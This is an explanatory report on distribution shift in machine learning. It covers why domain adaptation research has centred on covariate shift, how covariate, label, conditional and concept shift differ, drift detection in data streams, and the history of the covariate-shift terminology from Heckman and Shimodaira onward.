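# Why domain adaptation research has centred on covariate shift

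## What kinds of distribution shift are there?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model can keep working on data that differ from its training data. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with correct answers, assumes that training examples and future examples come from the same distribution, but often they do not. For example, a hospital may install a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients, who were younger, sicker or scanned on a different machine, and the model may then make many more errors than its builders measured. Researchers call the distribution of the training data the source, and the distribution on which the model has to perform the target. A difference between the two is a distribution shift, or dataset shift.

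Let x be the input, such as a scan, a sentence or a row of measurements, and let y be the label that the model has to predict. Statisticians call the components of x covariates or features. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label, and a shift means that the source distribution p_S(x,y) differs from the target distribution p_T(x,y). *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Yoo and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, describes the usual setting, in which the researcher has labelled pairs from p_S(x,y) and unlabelled inputs from p_T(x), and wants a model with low error on the target. This is called unsupervised domain adaptation because no target labels are available.

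Without target labels, the problem has no solution unless the researcher assumes something about the shift. Unlabelled target inputs can't rule out the possibility that every label has flipped, so that an input that was probably a yes in the source is now probably a no. Tasche (2026) shows in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that this holds generally, and that meaningful prediction of the target labels is not feasible without an assumption about the nature of the shift. The researcher has to assume that some part of the source carries over to the target. The familiar kinds of shift differ mainly in which part that is, and covariate shift is the most studied of them.

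### Two factorisations and four shifts

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), can be written as either of two products. The first, p(x)p(y|x), combines how often each input occurs with how probable each label is given that input. The second, p(y)p(x|y), combines how common each class is with how inputs are distributed within that class. The four standard shifts differ in which of these four distributions changes.

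In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of Twitter, which raised its character limit from 140 to 280 in 2017. A model trained on the shorter texts to track opinion about a politician is then applied to longer ones, but the added length does not make a comment more or less likely to be favourable.

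Label shift swaps the roles of x and y, so p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a model trained to read handwritten digits from 0 to 9 is now used to read binary numbers written by the same people. Eight of the ten classes no longer appear, but a handwritten 0 or 1 looks the same as before. This example too comes from González and colleagues, who use the older name, prior probability shift.

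Conditional shift is a change in p(x|y), or what members of a class look like. Liu and colleagues note that some street lamps glitter at night while others are dim, so the move from day to night does not change all the objects in a scene in the same way. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives a medical example, in which the symptoms of patients with a known disease could be distributed differently after COVID-19 arrived.

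The remaining kind is concept shift, a change in p(y|x). The same input now has a different label, or the same label with a different probability. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tomato, which is a vegetable in one country and a fruit in another. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* adds the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, and the names of soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

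### A test for a disease

A small example shows how p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) depend on one another. Let x be the result of a medical test (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and y the patient's true state (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy). In the source, half the patients have the disease, so p(y=1) = 0.5. The test is positive for 80% of the diseased, p(x=1|y=1) = 0.8, and for 20% of the healthy, p(x=1|y=0) = 0.2, so half of all tests are positive, p(x=1) = 0.5. Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), then gives a patient with a positive result a 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 probability of having the disease, and a patient with a negative result a probability of 0.2. The best prediction is therefore diseased after a positive result and healthy after a negative one, which is right 80% of the time.

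Now let the target differ from this source in four ways, one at a time.

| | Positive tests, p(x=1) | Diseased patients, p(y=1) | Positives among the diseased | Positives among the healthy | Diseased among the positives | Diseased among the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Covariate shift | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Label shift | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
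| Conditional shift | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Concept shift | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The third and fourth columns of figures together make up p(x|y), and the last two make up p(y|x).

In an example of covariate shift, the share of positive tests falls to 0.2 while p(y|x) stays at its source values. The share of diseased patients is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Patients who are diseased and test positive make up 0.16 of the total, so p(x=1|y=1) is now 0.5. A positive result still means a 0.8 probability of disease, and the old prediction rule is still the best one, although an auditor who measured only the share of diseased patients the test catches would conclude that the test had become much worse.

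Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the disease becomes rarer, so that p(y=1) falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the test behaves as before within the diseased and healthy groups. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, derive the general correction from Bayes' rule. It multiplies each source probability p_S(y|x) by the ratio p_T(y)/p_S(y), then rescales the results to sum to one. Here the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the diseased and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the healthy. For a positive test the two products are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the probability of disease drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If the disease were any rarer, the best prediction after a positive test would be "healthy".

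In the conditional shift, the disease is as common as in the source, but the test now detects only 60% of cases, perhaps because the infection has begun to present differently. The probability of disease after a positive result falls slightly, to 0.75, while the probability after a negative result rises considerably, to 0.33. The old rule is still the best one, but its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

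The last row is a pure concept shift, meaning that p(x) does not change. Half the tests are still positive, but the probability of disease after a positive test falls to 0.4, so the best prediction after a positive result changes from disease to healthy. A model that still predicted disease for every positive would be right 60% of the time, while calling everybody healthy would be right 70% of the time. The shift cannot be detected from the test results alone, because their distribution is the same as in the source.

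### Why the names overlap

The four kinds of shift in the table overlap. Under covariate shift, the test catches 50% of the diseased, down from 80%. This is a change in p(x|y), so taken literally it is a conditional shift as well. In the label-shift row, p(y|x) has changed, which is the definition of concept shift. In the concept-shift row, p(y) and p(x|y) have also changed.

The trouble arises because a definition normally mentions one or two of the four distributions, while Bayes' rule ties all four together. González and colleagues tabulated the standard definitions and found that those of covariate shift and label shift each leave two of the four distributions unspecified. They remark that researchers often don't say what happens to those two. It is therefore safer to identify a shift by what it holds fixed. Covariate shift fixes p(y|x), label shift fixes p(x|y), and the remaining quantities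 usually change. The names "conditional shift" and "concept shift" alone indicate only that something changes, so an author who wants to reason from them has to add what stays fixed, as in the last two rows of the table.

Label shift can change p(y|x) even when the definition of each class stays the same. For example, the probability that a patient with given symptoms has a disease depends on how common the disease is. Intuition goes wrong most easily with this kind of shift, and González and colleagues concede that, at first glance, p(y|x) seems as if it should not change.

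Covariate shift and label shift can hold at once. Suppose the test were perfect, always positive for the diseased and never for the healthy. If the disease then fell from 50% to 20% of patients, p(x) and p(y) would both change, but p(y|x) and p(x|y) would not. González and colleagues give the same kind of example, with two classes whose inputs occupy separate intervals on a line. To keep the two types of shift distinct, they require covariate shift to change p(x|y) as well. Both types can hold at once only with this kind of separation. Under covariate shift the ratio p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y) depends only on x, and under label shift it depends only on y. If every combination of x and y can occur, as with the imperfect test, a ratio that satisfies both conditions must be constant, so there is no shift.

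Covariate shift and label shift can also occur in sequence. Tasche analyses factorizable joint shift, in which the ratio p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y) is a product of one function of x and one function of y. Covariate shift is the special case where the function of y is constant, and label shift the case where the function of x is. He shows that any factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. For example, after the label shift in the row above, a clinic might select its patients by test result until half of them test positive again, as in the source. The probability of disease after a positive test would then be 0.5, down from 0.8 in the source. Someone who compared only the source and final distributions would call this a pure concept shift.

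Such a chain preserves the ratio of the odds of disease after a positive test to the odds after a negative one, which an arbitrary concept shift need not do. In the source these odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, a ratio of 16. After the chain they are 1 to 1 and 1 to 16, again a ratio of 16. With two test results and two states of health, a shift is factorizable exactly when it preserves this ratio. The conditional shift in the table lowers it to 6 and the concept shift to about 2.7, so no sequence of covariate and label shifts could have produced either.

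The type of shift also depends on which inputs one records. Suppose the 0.8 for a positive test is an average over equal numbers of older patients, for whom it is 0.9, and younger ones, for whom it is 0.7. In the target, three-quarters of the patients who test positive are young. If x includes age, p(y|x) is unchanged and this is covariate shift. If x is only the test result, the probability of disease after a positive test falls from 0.8 to 0.75, so the same difference between populations is a concept shift. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that covariate shift still holds after the inputs are reduced only if the reduced inputs keep, in a precise statistical sense, all the source information about the label, at least where the target contains no inputs that the source lacks. Label shift still holds after any such reduction, because if p(x|y) is the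 same in source and target, then so is the distribution within each class of anything computed from x.

The choice of labels likewise affects which kind of shift occurs. Ecologists who count plankton from photographs often group species into broader classes. When one species multiplies, its class becomes more common and the typical member looks different, so both p(y) and p(x|y) change. González and colleagues point out that there would have been only label shift if the ecologists had labelled every species separately.

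### What causes what

The definitions so far describe shifts only in terms of probabilities. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this the "mechanistic" way to classify shifts and contrasts it with a "causal" one, which starts from how the data came about.

The causal version goes back to a dispute about how to evaluate classifiers. Webb and Ting had objected to the common assumption that a class can become more or less frequent while its members look the same. Their example was a golfer who plays only when he is free of commitments and conditions are pleasant. If the weather worsens, he plays less often and more of the days he doesn't play are unpleasant, so p(x|y) changes along with p(y). Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, agreed about the golfer but denied that he was typical. In his case the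 inputs cause the label, whereas in diagnosing an infection the label causes the inputs, because the organism produces the fever and the cough. During an epidemic more people are infected, but each of them should have much the same symptoms as before, "barring a mutation of the organism". Their second example comes from manufacturing, where ageing heating elements on a production line cause more fluorescent tubes to come out with a bad coating, but the bad coatings look the same as before.

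Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, built this distinction into their definitions. They restrict covariate shift to problems where x causes y, and prior probability shift (label shift) to problems where y causes x. If the golfer's decision depends on the weather, a change in the weather gives no reason to expect a change in how he decides, so it is natural to hold p(y|x) fixed. If a disease produces symptoms, its spread gives no reason to expect new symptoms, so it is natural to hold p(x|y) fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes a milder position, calling covariate shift the natural assumption where one believes that x causes y.

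This seems right as a guide to which assumption is plausible, but it is harder to defend as part of a definition, partly because the direction of causation is not always clear. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as their typical case of x causing y, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach had put mobile phone fraud in the opposite group, reasoning that fraudsters and honest customers are two populations that each produce their own pattern of calls. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the direction is just as open to argument for images and their labels.

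Selection can produce the pattern of covariate shift even when y causes x, a case the strict definition excludes. In the disease test, where y causes x, suppose a follow-up study recruits every patient with a negative result but only one in four of those with a positive result, because the others have gone straight to treatment. The share of positive results falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the probability of disease given a positive result stays the same, exactly as in the covariate-shift row of the table. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list selection that depends only on x as a possible cause of covariate shift. But when y causes x, their taxonomy puts a target in which both p(y) and p(x|y) have changed in a residual class, which they considered "impossible to solve". The follow-up study strictly belongs in that class, even though the old prediction rule needs no correction. The probabilistic definitions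 handle this case better, and the causal reading is more useful as a reason to believe that one of them holds.

### Different names for the same thing

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers were using terms inconsistently. Most authors they quote take covariate shift to mean that p(y|x) stays the same, but Cieslak and Chawla, in a paper on monitoring classifiers, had defined it as a case where p(y|x) changes. Bickel and colleagues gave two definitions in a single article, one that lets the training and test distributions differ arbitrarily and another that requires p(y|x) to be the same in both. Label shift has many names, and González and colleagues list prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift, among others.

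Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who tried to standardise the terminology, define prior probability shift correctly in the body of their paper, with p(x|y) fixed, but the list of recommended terms in their conclusion mistakenly has p(y|x) fixed instead. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the same incorrect definition under the name label shift. The difference matters because p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs. If p(y|x) stays the same and p(y) changes, then p(x) must have changed, so the formula describes covariate shift.

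"Concept shift" needs the most care because papers define it differently. Lemberger and Panico use it for a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed, and call it concept drift when the change happens over time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the same definition where x causes y, but where y causes x they apply the name to a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed, which Liu and colleagues would call conditional shift. The mutated organism is therefore an example of concept shift or conditional shift, depending on the paper. For Webb, Lee and colleagues, who study data that arrive in a continuous stream, a concept is the whole joint distribution p(x,y), so any shift counts as concept drift. Some recent work avoids the word "concept" by naming the distribution that changes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), for example, uses "X shift" for covariate shift and "Y|X shift" for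 concept shift.

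## Are other shifts really rarely studied?

Domain adaptation researchers often say that covariate shift gets most of the attention and the other shifts get little. This is hard to check, partly because of the naming problems just described. A search for "concept shift" finds papers on several subjects and misses others that use another name. There seems to be no published count of papers by type of shift, so the claim rests on the judgement of people who know the field. They agree that covariate shift gets the most attention, but disagree about how little the other shifts are studied.

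In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues called covariate shift "probably the most studied type of shift", but wrote that label shift had "also been studied deeply". Some researchers adjusted a trained classifier to the new class frequencies, usually using unlabelled target data. Others chose their classifier by a measure that ideally doesn't depend on class frequencies, such as the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags. Concept shift received the least attention. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered it the hardest shift that anyone had tackled, and noted that the first collected volume on dataset shift, from 2009, did not mention it. Their overview of solutions has a paragraph on covariate shift and another on label shift, but none on concept shift.

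Ten years later, in their review of deep unsupervised domain adaptation, Liu and colleagues gave the popularity of covariate shift as a reason to concentrate on it. They wrote that researchers had not investigated label and concept shift extensively but had produced "numerous works" on covariate or conditional shift. Some work on label shift is called partial domain adaptation, which Liu and colleagues describe as the special case where the target lacks some of the source classes.

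Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, call covariate shift "perhaps the most widely adopted assumption" about distribution shift. But they name label shift as the other of the two most popular assumptions, and they report growing interest in label shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) instead reports that label shift receives "surprisingly little attention" in work on domain shift, although it is perhaps the easiest shift to measure. This may not contradict Moreno-Torres and colleagues, because their 2012 review drew on data mining and pattern recognition, including the long debate about ROC curves, whereas the TableShift paper describes the domain-shift literature.

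Researchers agree more closely about how much concept shift has been studied. In 2023, González and colleagues knew of no quantification method designed for concept shift. Quantification is the task of estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled data.

A more recent survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), divides the field into covariate shift and concept shift, and puts domain adaptation under covariate shift. It formally defines concept shift as a change in p(y|x), but mainly uses the term for the appearance of new classes, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown a fox. Cats and dogs are still labelled as before, and a good classifier would decline to label the fox. This problem has its own literature, but it differs from a change in the criteria for a diagnosis. Counting papers by the names of the shifts would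 therefore overestimate the work on concept shift as this report defines it.

### Concept drift in data streams

The claim is much less accurate for research on data that arrive continuously. Researchers who study such data streams trace their work on concept drift back to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger, more than a decade before covariate shift was named. Widmer and Kubat, who published another early paper, on "concept drift and hidden contexts", in 1996, also developed the FLORA family of algorithms. One of these, FLORA2, learns rules from a window of recent examples, monitors how well the rules perform, and adjusts the size of the window accordingly. Such methods usually shorten the window when the concept seems to have changed, so that the model no longer relies on outdated examples.

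*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes "real" concept drift, a change in p(y|x), from "virtual" drift, a change in p(x). Its example of real drift is a person who reads property news while looking for a flat, and who finds articles about dwelling houses relevant but not those about holiday homes. Once the reader has bought a house and starts to plan a holiday, the relevance of the two reverses, although the newspaper still publishes the same mix of articles.

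Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues devote their survey mainly to real drift and leave out drift detectable from the inputs alone, which is nearly the reverse of what Liu and colleagues chose. Gama and colleagues also remark that Moreno-Torres and colleagues had mostly left out work on concept drift. The 2012 judgement about which shift was most studied therefore came from a review that covered little of the research on changes in p(y|x).

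Research on concept drift is extensive. A bibliometric study, *Concept drift from 1980 to 2020*, found 1,564 related publications in the core collection of the Web of Science, a database of academic literature. This figure doesn't show which shift is studied most, because there is no matching figure for covariate shift. Many researchers also call any change in the joint distribution concept drift, so some of these publications presumably deal with changes in p(x). *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) allows a rougher comparison. For the years 2018 to 2023, it lists fifteen surveys of domain shift and related topics, and thirteen of concept drift. The list was not meant to be exhaustive, but the similar counts suggest that concept drift is not a neglected subject.

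### How a drift detector works

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method in *Learning with Drift Detection*. The method can be attached to any learning algorithm and signals drift using only a record of which predictions were right.

Examples arrive one at a time. The model predicts a label, the true label then becomes known, and the method notes whether the prediction was wrong. After i examples, let p_i be the share of wrong predictions so far. Its standard deviation, which measures how far it is likely to stray by chance, is

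s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i)

While the distribution stays the same, a model that keeps learning should make fewer errors as it sees more examples, so p_i should fall or level off. A marked rise suggests that the distribution has changed. To judge what counts as marked, the method stores the values of p_i and s_i from the moment when their sum was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It then checks every new example against two thresholds:

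- Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
- Drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

The method stores incoming examples from the warning onwards. If the error falls again, the method treats the warning as a false alarm. If the error reaches the drift threshold, it discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples stored since the warning.

The disease test from the previous section shows how fast this is. Suppose a clinic has applied the rule "positive means diseased" to 1,000 patients and misclassified 20% of them, so p_i is 0.2 and s_i is about 0.0126. If this is the lowest point so far, the warning threshold is 0.225 and the drift threshold is 0.238. Then the concept shift from the table occurs, and the rule misclassifies 40% of patients. If the errors are evenly spaced, the warning comes after about 70 more patients and the drift alarm after about 150. By the time of the alarm, the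 running error rate has risen only to 22.6%, and the clinic can learn a new rule from the roughly 80 patients seen since the warning.

The delay grows with the length of the stable period, because p_i averages over all the patients so far. With 10,000 patients before the change, the drift alarm would come about 420 patients after it.

The method reacts to errors, whatever type of shift causes them. In the table, the covariate shift and the label shift both leave the old rule wrong for 20% of patients, so neither would set off an alarm. This is true even though the label shift changes what a positive result means. The conditional shift raises the error to 30%, so it would set off an alarm. The clinic can therefore learn from an alarm that its rule has become worse, but not which of the four distributions is responsible.

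Gama, Medas and colleagues tested the detector on eight artificial datasets with three learning algorithms. In one dataset, SINE1, a curve separates positive from negative points in a square, and all the labels reverse after 1,000 examples. A neural network's final error rate was 48.9% without the detector, about as bad as guessing, and 1.9% with it. For decision trees, the detector reduced the error rate from 49.0% to 8.1%. But a perceptron, which can only separate classes with a straight line, gained little on any dataset and did slightly worse on three.

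They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, from May 1996 to December 1998, to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. On the last day of data, a decision tree trained on all the earlier records had an error rate of 18.7%, and one trained on only the last year had 12.5%. The detector selected the most recent 3,836 records, and a tree trained on those had 10.4%. The researchers also tried 134 different starting points for the training data and checked each against the test labels, which would not be available in practice. The best of these matched the detector's 10.4%. They did not know whether or when the market had drifted, so the result shows that the method chose good training data, but not that it found a real change in p(y|x). On census data collected at a single time, where they expected no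 drift, the method never raised an alarm.

### Who gets the true labels

The detector needs true labels, which unsupervised domain adaptation lacks for the target. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues describe learning from a stream as a loop with three steps: predict the label, compare the prediction with the true label once it arrives, and update the model. For electricity prices, the true label arrives soon after the prediction. In unsupervised domain adaptation it never does, so nobody can make the comparison or calculate the error rate on the target.

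Access to new labels matters a great deal in SINE1, where the labels flip while the inputs stay the same. A researcher who had only the new inputs would have no reason to replace the old model, even though it would be wrong about nearly every point. The change is among the easiest to detect once true labels are available.

The difference between the fields depends more on whether labels are available than on whether the data arrive in a stream. Test-time adaptation, for example, adapts a model to a stream of unlabelled data by updating it on each small batch of test inputs, with training objectives that require no labels. Stream researchers who lack labels usually compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of older ones, as Li and colleagues describe. This can reveal a change in p(x) but not a change in p(y|x) alone, so they also end up studying mainly the inputs.

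In many real applications, labels arrive late or for only some cases. A bank finds out whether a borrower has defaulted only months or years after the loan, and a hospital may confirm a diagnosis for some patients and not for others. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that most work on concept drift assumed labels would arrive immediately, and that researchers had only begun to study delayed or missing ones. Interest has grown since, and three of the thirteen drift surveys that Li and colleagues list are about unsupervised methods.

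Economists studied one version of the problem without target labels long before this work. A bank that wants to predict repayment knows the outcome only for the applicants it approved. If loan officers relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, approved applicants will repay more reliably than other applicants with the same income and history. If x is the recorded data, p(y|x) then differs between approved applicants and applicants in general, which is a concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the best-known correction, which Heckman published in 1979. He assumed that the outcome and the selection each depend linearly on recorded variables, with normally distributed noise terms that may be correlated.

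In the bank's case, the correction starts with a model of approval, fitted to all applicants. From this model the analyst computes for each approved applicant the quantity

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

where z is the applicant's predicted tendency to be approved, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The value of λ is high for people who were approved against the odds, and who therefore probably had something unrecorded in their favour. Adding λ as an extra input to the model of repayment separates the effect of this hidden advantage from the effects of income and history. The price is a set of strong assumptions. The method also needs variables that help to predict approval but play no part in the repayment model, and without them it has little power to correct the bias.

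### Attempts to join the two fields

Li and colleagues try to unite research on domain shift and concept drift as a single problem, which they call data change. In their scheme, the source domain corresponds to the earlier state of a data stream, and the target domain to its state after the change. They sort the methods of both fields by when an engineer would need them. The first group detects that the data have changed, and the second adapts the model. A third group deals with further difficulties, such as unreliable labels, the need for speed, and neural networks' tendency to lose old knowledge when they train on new data.

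The two fields have much in common. Researchers in both update only part of a network to save computation, and both use regularisation, which adds constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Some have also borrowed test problems. Taufique and colleagues, for example, redesigned datasets made for domain shift so that the change would happen gradually, as in a data stream.

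But when Li and colleagues list the corresponding terms of the two fields, they contrast batches with streams and leave out the availability of true labels. This makes the fields look closer than they are. The Drift Detection Method could run on a batch of labelled target data by taking the examples in order, but it could not run on an unlabelled stream.

Li and colleagues also report that stream researchers have paid less attention to changes in p(y) than to changes in p(x|y). The 2004 experiments are an example, since Gama, Medas and colleagues kept both classes at 50% of the examples throughout their artificial datasets. If Li and colleagues are right, label shift gets less attention in both fields, though their discussion of it also covers human labelling errors, which are a different problem.

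A more recent paper, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derives a single bound on a model's error that includes both shifts, and a way to estimate each from a finite sample. The usual measure of concept shift compares p(y|x) in the source and the target, which is meaningless at an input that occurs in only one of them, so the paper introduces a measure that remains well defined there. Measuring concept shift this way still requires target labels.

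The claim that the other shifts are rarely studied is too broad. Concept shift has a large literature in fields where the true labels eventually arrive, and statisticians also study it as posterior drift. The case of label shift is less clear, because researchers can estimate it from unlabelled target data under suitable assumptions and experts disagree about how much attention it gets. The other shifts are neglected mainly where target labels are missing, and concept shift is the most neglected there.

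## How did covariate shift become the default?

Economists and survey statisticians knew long before machine learning researchers that a sample can differ from the population it comes from. They called this sample selection bias, and economists were mainly interested in cases where covariate shift does not hold. Covariate shift became the standard assumption between about 2000 and 2015. It started as a special case with a neat solution and eventually became part of the definition of domain adaptation.

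### Selection bias in economics and surveys

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applied a correction for selection bias to the labour supply of women. An economist can observe wages only for women who have a job, just as a bank can observe repayment only for the applicants it approved. Women decide whether to work partly based on what they could earn, so this too is a concept shift. Heckman treated the bias as a specification error, like leaving a necessary variable out of a regression.

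The bias in Heckman's model comes from the correlation between two noise terms, one for the wage and one for the decision to work. Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) that if the two terms are independent, the bias disappears and only simple covariate shift remains.

Statisticians who work with missing data make the same distinction. As Moreno-Torres and colleagues explain, data are "missing at random" if selection depends on x but not on y once x is known, and this can produce covariate shift. If selection also depends on y, the data are "missing not at random", and the result can be covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture. Heckman's correction is for data missing not at random.

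Survey statisticians often have the easier problem because they choose the sample themselves. Suppose a polling firm oversamples small regions to get enough answers from each. The firm knows where every respondent lives, and choosing people by region doesn't change how people in a region answer. It can therefore correct the national figures by giving respondents from those regions less weight.

### A term for a paper title

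The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). His examples were sample surveys and designed experiments, where the researcher has some control over the inputs. A chemist might test a reaction at evenly spaced temperatures, although the factory will mostly run it at high temperatures. The choice of temperatures doesn't affect how the reaction behaves at any one of them, so p(y|x) stays the same by design.

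Such a shift needs no correction if the model can express the true relationship. Statisticians call a model misspecified if it cannot. For example, if the yield of the reaction follows a curve and the chemist fits a straight line, the line that fits best over all the temperatures will differ from the line that fits best over the hot ones. Shimodaira showed that for a misspecified model, given enough data, the best correction is to weight each observation by the ratio of its density in the population to its density in the sample. He acknowledged that survey statisticians already used this method, under the name pseudo-maximum likelihood estimation.

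Shimodaira looked back on the paper in the last chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. At a workshop in Tokyo, the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari had asked why people called it covariate shift, and Shimodaira answered that he had come up with the term for his paper's title. He added that his main contribution was a criterion for choosing weights that improve on the plain density ratio when data are limited, rather than the weighting itself.

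He also explained that covariate shift had been a good problem to work on because, although it is only a special form of selection bias, its simple structure "made it easy to be solved clearly". Selection bias without a specific structure is difficult, and researchers may have to give up on unbiased estimates and instead study how much their conclusions depend on the sampling being random. That is a reason to study covariate shift, but it is not evidence of how often covariate shift occurs. Shimodaira had moved on to other work, partly because, in his words, "I did not have a good application for covariate shift".

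### Selection bias reaches machine learning

Machine learning researchers began to discuss selection bias only around 2004. Matthias Hein suggests a reason in *Binary Classification under Sample Selection Bias* (2008), a preprint of his chapter for the 2009 book. He says one could argue that the bias arises only when somebody has chosen the training set badly. On that view, the remedy is to collect better data.

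One of the first papers, *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004), took the problem from econometrics, restated it in machine learning terms and examined how it affects several well-known learning methods. *A Literature Survey on Domain Adaptation of Statistical Classifiers* (Jiang, 2008) lists Zadrozny's work among the methods for covariate shift, which apply when selection depends on the inputs alone. Zadrozny and Charles Elkan had also tried the harder problem, where selection depends on more than the inputs. They adapted Heckman's procedure to classifiers by training one model to predict which examples enter the sample and feeding its predictions to a second model that predicts the label. According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, this worked in a real application but had no theoretical guarantees.

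The term "selection bias" gradually lost its original meaning. Some machine learning authors used it as a synonym for covariate shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues objected to this in 2012. A reader who took the two to be the same could easily think that methods for covariate shift also dealt with Heckman's problem, when those methods assume that the problem is absent.

### The 2006 workshop

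In December 2006 Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence held a workshop called *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions* at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The title referred only to the inputs. The organisers wrote that in practice researchers very often face training and test data with the same p(y|x) but different p(x). Their example was again experimental design, where the rules for collecting good training data can lead to inputs quite unlike those the model is later used on.

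A participant's blog post, *Learning when test and train inputs have different distributions* (2007), described the topic as closely related to domain adaptation, or "really just a different name" for it. The post illustrates the problem with an insurer that wants to predict claims but has records only for the people it has insured. This example may not fit the workshop's title, because p(y|x) will also differ if the insurer rejected some applicants for reasons it never recorded.

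Not everybody at the workshop limited the problem to changes in the input distribution. Storkey (2007) called his talk *When Training and Test Distributions are Different*, which leaves open what has changed. Another participant said in *Back from NIPS 2006* (2006) that background knowledge is indispensable for this topic.

A year later Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, reported that learning under covariate shift was attracting a lot of attention. They justified the assumption briefly, writing that covariate shift is "conceivable" in applications such as robot control, spam filtering and brain-computer interfaces. In their view, the main open problem was estimating the importance weights accurately. This problem is much narrower than deciding what to do when source and target differ, and researchers could compare their solutions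 on standard datasets.

The experiments by Sugiyama and colleagues show how easy such a comparison was to set up. They rescaled every input feature in nine standard datasets to run from 0 to 1. In each trial they picked one feature at random and drew rows for the test set, accepting each with a probability of four times the square of that feature, up to a maximum of 1. A row with a value of 0.25 was therefore accepted a quarter of the time, and a row with a value of 0.5 or more was always accepted. They drew the training rows from the remaining data without this filter. Acceptance depended only on x, so p(y|x) was the same in both sets, apart from chance.

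They then compared several ways of estimating the weights over 100 trials per dataset, scaling the results so that a model without weights had an average error of 1. Their own method averaged 0.94. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other averaged 1.07, which was worse than no correction. Kernel mean matching ranged from 0.98 to 1.20, depending on how they set one of its parameters. The gain was therefore modest, even though they had constructed the data so that the assumption held. Researchers could run this kind of test on any dataset, without first finding a real case of covariate shift.

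### The 2009 book

The workshop led to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, whose editors describe covariate shift as a simpler case of the general problem. The book's first two parts, on concepts and theory, are fairly broad. All five chapters on algorithms are in the third part, titled "Algorithms for Covariate Shift".

Two of those chapters deal partly with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the inputs to be labelled. As in the chemist's experiment, the choice cannot affect p(y|x), so covariate shift is an accurate description. Two more are about importance weights. The last, by Amir Globerson and colleagues, concerns an adversary who deletes features, such as a spammer who leaves out the words a filter looks for. Globerson and colleagues trained a classifier to withstand the most damaging deletions. On a spam dataset with training emails from one inbox and test emails from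 three others, it classified 86.6% of the test emails correctly, compared with 77.2% for a standard method.

Once spammers avoid a telltale word, an email without it is more likely to be spam than a similar email was in the training data. This changes p(y|x), so strictly speaking it is not covariate shift, but the chapter is called "An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift". By 2009, researchers seem to have already been using the term loosely for any difference that shows up in the inputs.

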